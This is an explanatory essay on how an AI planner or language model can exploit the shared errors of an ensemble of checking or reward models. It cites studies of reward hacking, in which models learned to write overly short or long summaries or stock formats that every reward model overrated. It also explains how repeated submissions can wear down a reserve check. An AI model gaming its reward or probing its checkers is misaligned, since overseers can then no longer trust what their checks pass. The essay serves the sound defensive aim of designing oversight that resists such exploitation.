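Suppose every model misses the same 0.1 per cent of unsafe plans, those that save money by cutting staff just before a second wave. Each model also has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing the hazard in any other unsafe plan. The correlation between any two models' errors is then only about 0.009, close to the zero expected if the errors were fully independent. Yet the shared blind spot accounts for half of the unsafe plans that pass all the checks when there are three models, and practically all of them when there are ten.

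A planner that tries 1,000 randomly chosen unsafe plans has a 63 per cent chance of hitting the blind spot at least once, and adding models of the same kind doesn't lower that chance. A capable planner won't choose at random. If it learns that autumn cuts are cheap and pass every model, it will propose more of them. When a planner can search thoroughly, safety depends mainly on whether any attractive unsafe plan passes every model, however rare such plans are.

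### What happened with ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models have the same problem. They often train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. The reward model is like the city's check and the language model is like the planner, although a reward model scores text and doesn't describe an environment.

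Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether several reward models would be harder to exploit than one. They trained five base models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text each model learned from. For each task, they then fine-tuned every base model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models at each size. The tasks were summarising online posts, giving helpful replies, and writing summaries that agreed with their source.

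On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. But their scores diverged on answers that one of them had picked as the best of several. Reward models built on other base models scored those answers much lower than reward models built on the same base. When two reward models with different bases each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time on both the post summaries and the helpful replies. Agreement fell further as a language model was trained against one of the reward models, especially when the language model was free to move far from its starting point.

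Groups of five reward models did better than single models, and groups whose members had different base models did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. This suggests that, when AIs build world models, using builders with different base models matters more than repeating the fine-tuning of one base model.

But even the more varied groups of reward models didn't eliminate reward hacking. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and those trained to be helpful overused stock formats. All the reward models in a group gave high scores to these habits, so combining their scores didn't prevent them.

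Eisenstein and colleagues also tried several ways of combining scores, including the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement. Taking the lowest score, the closest equivalent of joint acceptance, worked less well than the others. This is only weak evidence against joint acceptance for safety checks, because the aim was to produce good answers on average, not to block every bad one.

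A recent proof explains both the benefit and its limit. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study a language model that maximises its reward minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The ideal result gives each answer y the probability

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ)

Here p₀ is the original probability, r is the reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer's reward is too high by b, the answer becomes e^(b/λ) times too likely compared with correctly scored answers.

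Suppose λ is 0.2 and an ensemble averages the scores of five judges. If one judge scores a bad answer 1 point too high, the average is 0.2 too high, and the answer becomes e¹, or 2.7, times too likely. If all five make the mistake, the factor is e⁵, or 148. Halving λ, which lets the language model search more aggressively, squares both factors, to about 7 and 22,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the errors are unbiased, a growing ensemble approaches the result of a perfect reward model. If the judges share an error, the language model can still exploit it, however many judges there are.

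Their experiments on safety and summarisation show that a planner doesn't need to be sophisticated. Generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to the best possible reward for a given departure from the original model, and did better than the usual training methods. An AI planner that writes thousands of staffing plans and keeps the best-scoring one could be very good at finding the models' errors.

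One precaution is to withhold a model from the planner and use it only for a final check. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, then used one to train a language model and the other to measure the results. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues think this gap may understate the problem, because both reward models started from base models trained on the same text. The city's reserve model should therefore come from a different builder and preferably be built from different sources.

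The reserve model also stops being a reserve if the planner can keep submitting plans to it. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of the unsafe plans that have passed the other models, independently each time. If the planner submits another unsafe plan after each rejection, the chance that one gets through within 20 attempts is 88 per cent. After a rejection, people should therefore look for the error in the other models before the planner tries again.
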